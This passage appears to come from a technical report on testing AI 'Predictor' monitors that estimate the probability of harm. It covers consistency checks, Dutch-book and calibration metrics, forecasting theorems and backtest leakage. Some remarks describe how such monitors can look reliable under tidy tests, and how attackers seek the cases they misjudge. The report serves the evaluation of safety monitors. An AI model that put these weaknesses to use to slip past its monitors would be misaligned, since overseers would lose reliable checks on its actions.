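A similar approach worked on a model that judged whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed the verdict only when the model's original estimate was close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model attended to most reversed half of its findings of no violation. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence about inputs chosen to cause a failure.

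### GPT-4's forecasts

The language models did much worse than Leela. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 13% of reworded questions and on 11% of pairs of opposite questions, such as whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035. On 16% of questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100 metres world record, its predictions for successive years were badly out of order.

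The failure rate was 59% on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). This rate can't be compared with the others because the score was the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities for opposite questions had to add up to 20 points more or less than 100%.

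Randomness explained few of the strong violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times without rewording it, they found less than a fifth as many as when they reworded it.

### From base questions to ten checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated these tests and scored the results on a common scale. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended, so the forecasts could also be scored for accuracy.

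A language model then turned the base questions into related sets. From "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?" it could write "Will both happen?" and "Will either happen?" To avoid absurd combinations, such as a company's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, Paleka and colleagues used a model to rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the highest-rated pairs. They used another model call to reject sets whose questions weren't logically related in the intended way. The forecaster then answered each question separately.

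The table lists the ten checks and how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each one on the questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What coherence requires | o1-mini failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
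|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings have the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no more than P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
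| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = its average over B and not B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

### The arbitrage and frequentist metrics

The figures in the table use what Paleka and colleagues call the arbitrage metric. It treats each answer as the opening price of a ticket in a market where prices move as people trade. (If prices stayed fixed, a trader could repeat a winning combination forever and the profit would have no limit.) A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it does not. The metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a forecaster who gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, this is

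$$V = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first ticket and gains 0.117 on the second. If it does not, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

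Their frequentist metric allows for noise. It imagines a forecaster with a correct model of the world who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. That forecaster's answers would vary a little by chance, so a check fails only if the discrepancy is more than 2.58 standard deviations from what coherence requires. For negation, this means

$$\frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}} > 0.129 .$$

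Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail, while 50% and 59% score 0.128 and pass. The number 400 is a choice about how strict the test should be, not an estimate of any model's noise.

Both metrics penalize inconsistent forecasts of rare harms only lightly. If a model answers 0.1% for data loss and 99% for no data loss, its answers imply data-loss probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference. Yet the guaranteed profit is only 0.005 and the frequentist score is 0.08, so the pair passes both tests. In 400 simulations, an event with a 1% chance would occur about four times, which is hard to distinguish from an event that hardly ever occurs.

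### Consistency and later accuracy

When Paleka and colleagues combined all ten checks, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. With the frequentist metric, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

Individual checks varied much more. The Cond check did well on both sets of questions, while Negation had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. ExpEvidence, the check closest to LawZero's comparison of direct and averaged answers, predicted accuracy poorly under the arbitrage metric. Under the frequentist metric, its correlation was 0.77 on questions from forecasting sites but 0.06 on news questions.

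These numbers come from only a few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluded any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. Even with fifteen independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.86.

They also acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores, so they may contain some information beyond general ability.

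### Dutch books in forecasts of share prices

Paleka and colleagues checked one rule at a time, so they could miss conflicts that appear only when many answers are combined. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used linear programming to search for a Dutch book across a whole set of answers. Andrews had proposed using de Finetti's theorem this way in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

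They showed fifteen models the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 distinct events, and asked about each event in a separate session. For each set of answers, they computed the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

In one example, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%, which is 3.34 percentage points more than their sum. If bets were priced at these probabilities and each paid out a third of a dollar, a trader could buy bets on the two narrow ranges, sell one on the combined range, and make about 1.1 cents whatever happened.

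This profit also puts a lower limit on the compute gap. It equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. The posterior is coherent, so in the example at least one answer is 1.1 percentage points or more from it.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because daily returns are hard to predict. Even so, the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence scores were statistically distinguishable for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but Brier scores for only 32. Some models' training data ran past the forecast dates, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

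Most of the further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, and they show how much coherence depends on the questions and the prompt:

- Questions that linked two shares or two days produced more incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same.
- Irrelevant notes from the user, such as having had coffee that morning, usually increased incoherence. A gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had one of the largest effects, and irrelevant details could raise the profit about tenfold.
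- Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence.
- Averaging five repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

A tester who puts all the questions in one tidy prompt could therefore get a near-perfect result for a system that is incoherent in use. A monitor such as the Predictor would receive its questions at different times, along with a lot of irrelevant detail. The method also works for outcomes that nobody can yet check. The average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents for daily returns two to ten years ahead, over three times the average for the next day's return.

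Incoherent answers must also be somewhat miscalibrated. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that the smallest miscalibration compatible with a set of answers equals the largest expected profit of a bettor who assumes the worst outcome on every question. This minimum is zero for coherent answers.

### Worldview consistency

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, argues that simple logical checks are no longer very useful for the best systems. The company reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that such checks catch only very bad forecasters and that frontier agents rarely fail them outright.

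It gives an example that passes every logical check. An agent says there is an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. These answers are coherent, because Austria is one of those countries and its probability is the lower of the two. But they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is an 87.5% chance that it invades Austria, which is absurd.

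To measure such problems, FutureSearch has a language model review an agent's forecasts in date order and adjust groups that make little sense together. The score is the average adjustment per question, in percentage points. FutureSearch tested nine agents this way on 1,430 yes-or-no questions from its benchmark. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the benchmark as 1,907 real questions with known answers, which agents research on a frozen snapshot of the internet so that they cannot look the answers up.

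The score ranged from 0.96 points per question for an agent based on Claude Opus 5, the most accurate, to 2.04 for one based on Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.85. Consistency distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score distinguished 22.

This is good evidence that the score tracks accuracy, but it is less clear that it measures only consistency. The reviewer has to judge that an invasion of Austria is unlikely, which is itself a forecast. An agent could score well because its answers fit together or because they resemble what the reviewer would have said. If the reviewer has good judgment, the score would correlate with accuracy in both cases. FutureSearch's figures do not separate these explanations.

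FutureSearch also argues that it takes effort to be consistent but wrong, because every forecast has to look reasonable and the errors have to be coordinated. This is plausible if the errors on different questions are unrelated. But a forecaster that never considers intruders would, without any effort, underestimate the risks of hijacking, data loss and stolen passwords together, and a reviewer who also overlooked intruders would find nothing to adjust.

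The claim that frontier agents rarely fail simple checks is also hard to generalise, since FutureSearch gives no failure rates. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. Its mean squared error on negation was 0.047, equivalent to the probabilities of an event and its negation missing a total of 100% by about 22 percentage points on every pair. It did better on nested events, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%, with an average violation of about 2 points. FutureSearch's agents use newer models and spend several minutes on each question, which may explain part of the difference. The recent models Potash tested also passed simple sum checks, but on self-contained puzzles that required no research.

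### Reasoning that moves in a predictable direction

A forecaster may give coherent answers but reach them by reasoning that mainly reinforces its first impression. When this happens, the slope that *Martingale Score* measures is positive. The paper tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper.

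The models reasoned step by step. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and, as an outside observer, estimated the probability of the answer after each step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on contested opinions. With a slope of 0.103, the change per step is about 6 percentage points higher for an opinion that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%.

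Higher scores were associated with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, but the study did not establish this for conference papers. The three slopes that were not positive are also puzzling. All three came from tests on conference papers in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief, and that instruction should have made the slopes more positive.

A positive slope may not mean that a model is stubborn. The model might start cautiously near 50% and become more confident as it works through what it already knows. Its changes would be predictable, but its final answer could be better than its first. The link between positive slopes and worse forecasts is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, but it comes from comparing groups of answers and doesn't show that a particular change was a mistake.

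Errors in measuring beliefs can also distort the slope. When the observer overestimates a starting belief by chance, the next change looks too low. If independent errors of this kind account for a tenth of the variation in the measured starting beliefs, a perfect Bayesian would score −0.1 instead of zero. This bias could hide entrenchment or be mistaken for overreaction, so *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* introduced a correction for it.

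### What the correlations imply for one forecaster

Most of these studies find that more consistent forecasters are more accurate. Someone could reasonably use consistency to choose between two ordinary language models before any outcomes are known. LawZero's question is different, because a guardrail relies on one Predictor's answer about one action.

A correlation across forecasters does not show which of a forecaster's answers are wrong, or that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues altered forecasts to remove arbitrage and saw no reliable gain in accuracy. Potash's comparison within each model is more relevant to a single answer. Larger inconsistencies went with larger errors in that comparison, but many errors occurred without any inconsistency.

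The Brier score is also a poor measure of accuracy for rare harms. Suppose a kind of action causes harm 1% of the time. A forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 1%. The Brier scores of FutureSearch's second- and fourth-placed agents differ by about 0.003, nearly forty times as much. Even if consistency correlated perfectly with Brier scores, we would therefore learn almost nothing about tenfold errors in probabilities this small.

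Checks also lose power as models improve. Because o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks, a few hundred pairs were enough to measure its failure rate. A model that failed one pair in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of passing 500 pairs without a failure. Among models that pass nearly every check, differences in score are mostly noise, and most of their remaining errors do not produce contradictions.

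More complex checks can stay useful for longer as models improve. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, strong violations on negation fell from 53% with GPT-3.5 to 11% with GPT-4, but those on Bayes' rule fell only from 69% to 59%. A model may also do well on a simple check for a reason that doesn't carry over to other checks. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both, its strong violations on negation fell to 3%, but its violations on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%.

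## Calibration measured against outcomes

Once events have resolved, a tester can compare forecasts with what happened. The tester can learn little from a single outcome, because a 20% estimate of harm is compatible with both harm and no harm. Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts, and measuring it involves grouping similar ones. The choice of groups can change the result substantially.

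### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots forecast probabilities against observed frequencies. Testers usually sort the forecasts into ranges, called bins, and plot one point per bin. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that points above the diagonal mean events happened more often than forecast. When the events are harmful, this is the more dangerous direction of error because the forecasts understate the risk.

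The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big| .$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts fall in bin b, $\bar p_b$ is their average, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of those events that happened.

Suppose a monitor estimated the probability that each of ten suspicious scripts would destroy needed data.

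| Estimate | Scripts | Scripts that destroyed data | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Each group is off by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10. If a tester puts all ten scripts in one wide bin, the average estimate of 40% matches the four in ten that destroyed data, so the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. If the estimates differed very slightly from each other and each had its own narrow bin, every observed frequency would be 0% or 100%. The ECE would then be about 0.36, because chance variation in single outcomes would be counted as miscalibration.

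Even with sensible bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some error by chance. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE would average about 0.06. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models predict success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks and compared each model's error with the error expected from chance. No model's error was distinguishable from chance when each observed rate came from 40 tasks. With 1,507 tasks per rate, the errors were 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, well above the 0.6 points that chance could explain.

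The ECE can also be small despite a large error in a bin that the forecaster rarely uses. If 100 of 10,000 forecasts say 5% where the observed frequency is 45%, they add only 0.004 to the ECE. Some papers, including *CHAIN* (2026), also report the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.40 here. Ten equal-width bins are too coarse for rare harms, because estimates of 0.1% and 8.6% fall into the same bin.

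### Splitting the Brier score

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into sorting cases into groups and labelling each group with a probability. Calibration concerns only the labels. The Brier score covers both, and statisticians have long split it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}} .$$

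Each k is a group of cases with the same forecast $p_k$, and $\bar y$ is the overall frequency, or base rate. Resolution measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate, so higher resolution is better. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events.

For the ten scripts, the base rate is 40% and the base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's frequency is 20 points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Each label is off by 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

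A monitor that answered 40% for every script would have no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score would be 0.24. It would be useless for deciding which scripts to block, because a guardrail relying on it would have to block all ten or allow all ten.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners won, a rate of 20% rather than 10%. But the second set of forecasts is more useful and has a lower Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099), which is better.

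Miscalibrated probabilities are fairly easy to correct. Changing the monitor's 10% forecasts to 20% and its 70% forecasts to 60% would lower its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. That correction relies on already knowing the outcomes, but Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can get nearly the same gain as they go along, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when they gave that forecast. Correcting the probabilities this way cannot improve resolution, which requires telling the cases apart better.

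*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports language models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would reach completion. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from using the base rate. Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to outcomes, improved the score to 0.148. DeepSeek had ranked the trials fairly well by their chance of completion, but its probabilities were far too confident.

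### Calibration within groups

The forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning was calibrated, although it rained on 40% of humid days and 20% of clear ones. A monitor could have the same problem, with much worse consequences. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 requests a 1% probability of harm, and 100 of them cause harm. If 200 of the requests come from newly created accounts and 80 of those cause harm, the frequency of harm is 40% for new accounts and 0.2% for the rest.

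Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, so one request can belong to both "new accounts" and "requests at night". A simple method is to look for a group in which some forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance, move the forecast to that frequency, and repeat.

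Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases it affects times the square of the error. Moving the 200 new accounts from 1% to 40% lowers it by 0.02 × 0.39², or about 0.003. The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop.

This is a partial remedy. The tester has to be able to recognise the groups before the outcomes are known, which rules out a group such as "hijacked accounts". Each group also needs enough recorded outcomes, and a method of attack that appeared last week has none. (How many outcomes a tester needs for very rare harms is a problem of its own.)

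### What a Bayesian expects of their own record

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated, even on subsets of cases that someone else selects. He considers a forecaster who gives a probability each day for an event on the next day, knowing how all the earlier events turned out. A tester chooses which days to count. The choice can depend on anything known before the event, including the forecast, but not on the outcome.

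Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the selected days up to day k, and $p_k$ the share of those days on which the event happened. If all the forecasts come from one coherent probability distribution Π, and the tester keeps selecting days forever, then

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with } \Pi\text{-probability one.}$$

The reason is closely related to the martingale property. Given everything known so far, the forecaster expects each forecast to be neither too high nor too low on average, so the errors average out over many forecasts.

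The probability of one is the forecaster's own estimate, so a Bayesian who badly underestimates the risk of hijacking is just as certain of being calibrated as one who doesn't. Dawid regarded this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster must dismiss any evidence of miscalibration, however strong. Under some mild conditions, the forecasts will in fact be calibrated if the true process is among those the forecaster considers and there is enough data to identify it.

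Oakes (1985) showed that no prior can ensure calibration whatever happens. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast is at least 50 points from the observed frequency of rain, unless the forecaster randomises.

A fixed Predictor does not meet one of Dawid's conditions, because it does not learn the outcomes between questions. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) examines this case for events that the forecaster regards as interchangeable. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on these events only if the forecaster also regards them as independent.

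Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's backup system has a flaw that makes every clean-up script destroy data, and that without the flaw, no script does. For each of 1,000 scripts, the exact posterior probability that it destroys data is 10%. But the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%, so even a Predictor with no compute gap will look miscalibrated. A tester could restore Dawid's condition by including earlier outcomes in each question. The Predictor would then correctly answer 0% or 100% for every script after the first.

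### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result seemed impossible.

The forecaster has to randomise. The weather can depend on the forecaster's method and on all past forecasts, but not on the random draw for the current day, so it cannot follow the rule that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster also has to learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast.

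Hart proves the result by imagining a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day, round it and announce it, and the forecasts would be calibrated after enough days. The minimax theorem, a result about games with finitely many moves, then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every rainmaker. With N possible forecasts, it takes $N^3$ days to get the expected calibration error down to at most 1/N, which is 1,000 days for an error of 10% and a million for 1%.

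This trick is impossible without feedback. Suppose a forecaster has to answer every question before learning any outcomes, and the answers average 40%. If every event happens, the average gap is 60 points, and if none happens, it is 40 points. The two gaps add up to 100 points whatever the average answer is, so one of them is at least 50.

A fixed Predictor is in this position when it answers questions it did not choose. Good calibration is therefore evidence that its estimates reflect some information about the outcomes, though perhaps only the base rate. Developers could still introduce feedback by tuning successive versions on the same benchmark.

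In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a much broader class of tests. Fortnow and Vohra (2006) state his result in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of periods, and anyone who knows the true process passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that process is. Then some randomised method lets a forecaster with no knowledge of the process pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

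Sandroni's theorem applies to tests that use only the forecasts actually made and their outcomes. It assumes that the ignorant forecaster knows the test in advance, receives feedback and has unlimited computation. The theorem can cover checks of calibration within groups, but it does not cover a rule that the Brier score must be below 0.1, because someone who correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance would score 0.25 and fail. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

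Later work relaxes these conditions:

- **Limited computation.** Fortnow and Vohra describe a test on sequences that may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear after they gave them a very low probability. An ignorant forecaster who could always pass would be able to factor large numbers, which most computer scientists think is infeasible. However, *Can theories be tested?* proves that if an efficient program generates the data, an efficient but ignorant forecaster can pass every efficient test that reliably passes the truth.
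- **Hypothetical forecasts.** Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. It also uses the forecasts that the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently.
- **Restrictions on the process.** Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, find another such test for processes in which the order of outcomes does not matter. It needs infinitely many outcomes. With a finite number, an ignorant forecaster can still pass.

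Sandroni's theorem does not directly undermine a test of a fixed Predictor, because the Predictor receives no feedback and does not randomize its forecasts. A tester can also ask the Predictor about histories that never happened, which is rarely possible with a human weather forecaster. But these theorems concern whether a forecaster can pass a test without knowledge. A Predictor with some knowledge could pass a calibration test and still make large errors on individual questions.

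### How calibrated current models are

In October 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng) tested agents built on eight models. The agents answered 287 yes-or-no questions as if on 1 July 2026, using search tools that were meant to return only material published before then. The expected calibration error, computed with ten bins, was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. Their Brier scores were much closer, at about 0.173 and 0.181.

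With this many questions, chance alone could produce an error about as large as GPT-6 Astra's, so that error is not evidence of miscalibration. Claude Opus 5.5's error is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Searching for information reduced the ECE for seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its Brier score improved.

The answer was yes for 62% of the questions. A forecaster who knew this in advance and said 62% every time would have had a better ECE (zero) than all eight agents but a worse Brier score (0.236).

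ForecastBench is a live benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test therefore found no clear difference, but this does not show that the systems and superforecasters forecast equally well.

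Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The institute accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

ForecastBench ranks systems by a version of the Brier score that adjusts for question difficulty, so the ranking does not show how much of a system's error is miscalibration. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and systems may see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they received, and that none had clearly beaten it. A system that copies a well-calibrated price will also be well calibrated, but it has no price to copy on questions without a market, such as whether a particular script will destroy a company's backups.

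In the cancer trial forecasts, every model underestimated the completion rate. About 75% of the trials were completed, while the average forecast ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5. Claude still had the best Brier score after recalibration, 0.091.

On factual questions, measured calibration depends heavily on how the questions were chosen. In early 2025, leading models had calibration errors of more than 70 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But Humanity's Last Exam had kept questions that leading models got wrong. This breaks Dawid's rule that selection must not depend on the outcome, and even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected for its own mistakes. The result is still a concern for guardrails, because an attacker also looks for cases that the monitor gets wrong.

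Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on exam questions before training on human preferences, with an ECE of 0.007, but that its ECE rose to 0.074 afterwards.

### Training that rewards calibration

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, and the model has no reason to report its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

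$$R = y - (q-y)^2 ,$$

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model states 100%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the maximum for that answer.

An answer with probability p of being correct earns $p^2$ on average when the model states p as its confidence. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues prove the same result for other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, which earns zero.

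In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy. The gains extended to datasets outside the training domain. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this method by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) applied a similar idea to forecasting by training Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of real events. The trained model had a better Brier score, log score and ECE than Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large. The improvement carried over from automatically generated questions to Metaculus questions. This is some evidence of generalisation, but both sets are forecasting questions about public events.

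Wang and colleagues tested Jev and StartLux-Decision, two models whose developers had trained them to give calibrated probabilities. Neither could search for information, and both did worse than always stating the base rate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were about 0.260 and 0.245, compared with 0.236 for the base rate and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The results suggest that some calibration was lost on these questions, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster, however little information it has, does at least as well on average as one who always states the base rate. With only 287 questions, though, chance may account for part of the difference. If training for calibration can fail to carry over to questions about the economy and sport, developers cannot assume that it will carry over to questions about harm.

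### Problems with backtests

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Paleka and Goel's paper describes several ways the answer can reach the model.

A question may reveal its own answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another required no real forecasting.

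Search engines can also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date became strongly linked to politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Testers also cannot rely on a model's official knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit.

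Leaks can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose that events the model rates at 80% would normally happen 75% of the time. If leaks reveal the answer to a fifth of those questions, the observed frequency becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%.

Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their agents an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that agents got from searching both the archive and the web. A language model checked web pages for information from after the forecast date. When the researchers repeated the check more carefully on 3,087 pages, they found 14 that had wrongly passed.

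Another problem is that many outcomes may depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who assumes that one candidate will win gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1. If many models answer as if one candidate is certain to win, one that picked the winner will rank first, and its record will also look perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing from several dates. All 287 questions in the test by Wang and colleagues shared one date, so a single surprise could have affected many of them.

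Outcome records contain mistakes too. One automated method of deciding how questions turned out was wrong in 1% to 5% of cases. If a record wrongly lists 1% of harmless actions as harmful, a correct estimate of 0.1% will look eleven times too low. If nobody notices some of the real harm, estimates that are too low will look correct.

### The two gaps in an outcome record

Even a perfect record of outcomes does not separate the compute gap from the data gap. For one kind of query, the squared error of the Predictor's answer Q relative to the true probability $P^*$ is

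$$(Q-P^*)^2 = (Q-P_n)^2 + (P_n-P^*)^2 + 2\,(Q-P_n)(P_n-P^*) .$$

For the backup script (an answer of 3%, a posterior of 8.6% and a true rate of 20%), the total error is 289 squared percentage points, and only this total can be measured from outcomes. The compute gap contributes 31, the data gap contributes 130, and the other 128 arises because both errors are in the same direction.

An agent's forecasting record may also improve without its estimates getting closer to the Bayesian ideal. When an agent searches the web and its Brier score improves, the new evidence has changed the ideal posterior as well as the agent's answer.

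One way to partly separate the gaps is to give the same Predictor more computation but no new information, so that the posterior stays fixed. If the answer moves from 3% to 6%, at least one of the two answers must be 1.5 points or more from the posterior. The change does not show which answer is closer. Outcomes cannot show this either, because predictions can get worse while the compute gap shrinks, as with the networks trained on draws from urns.

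## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

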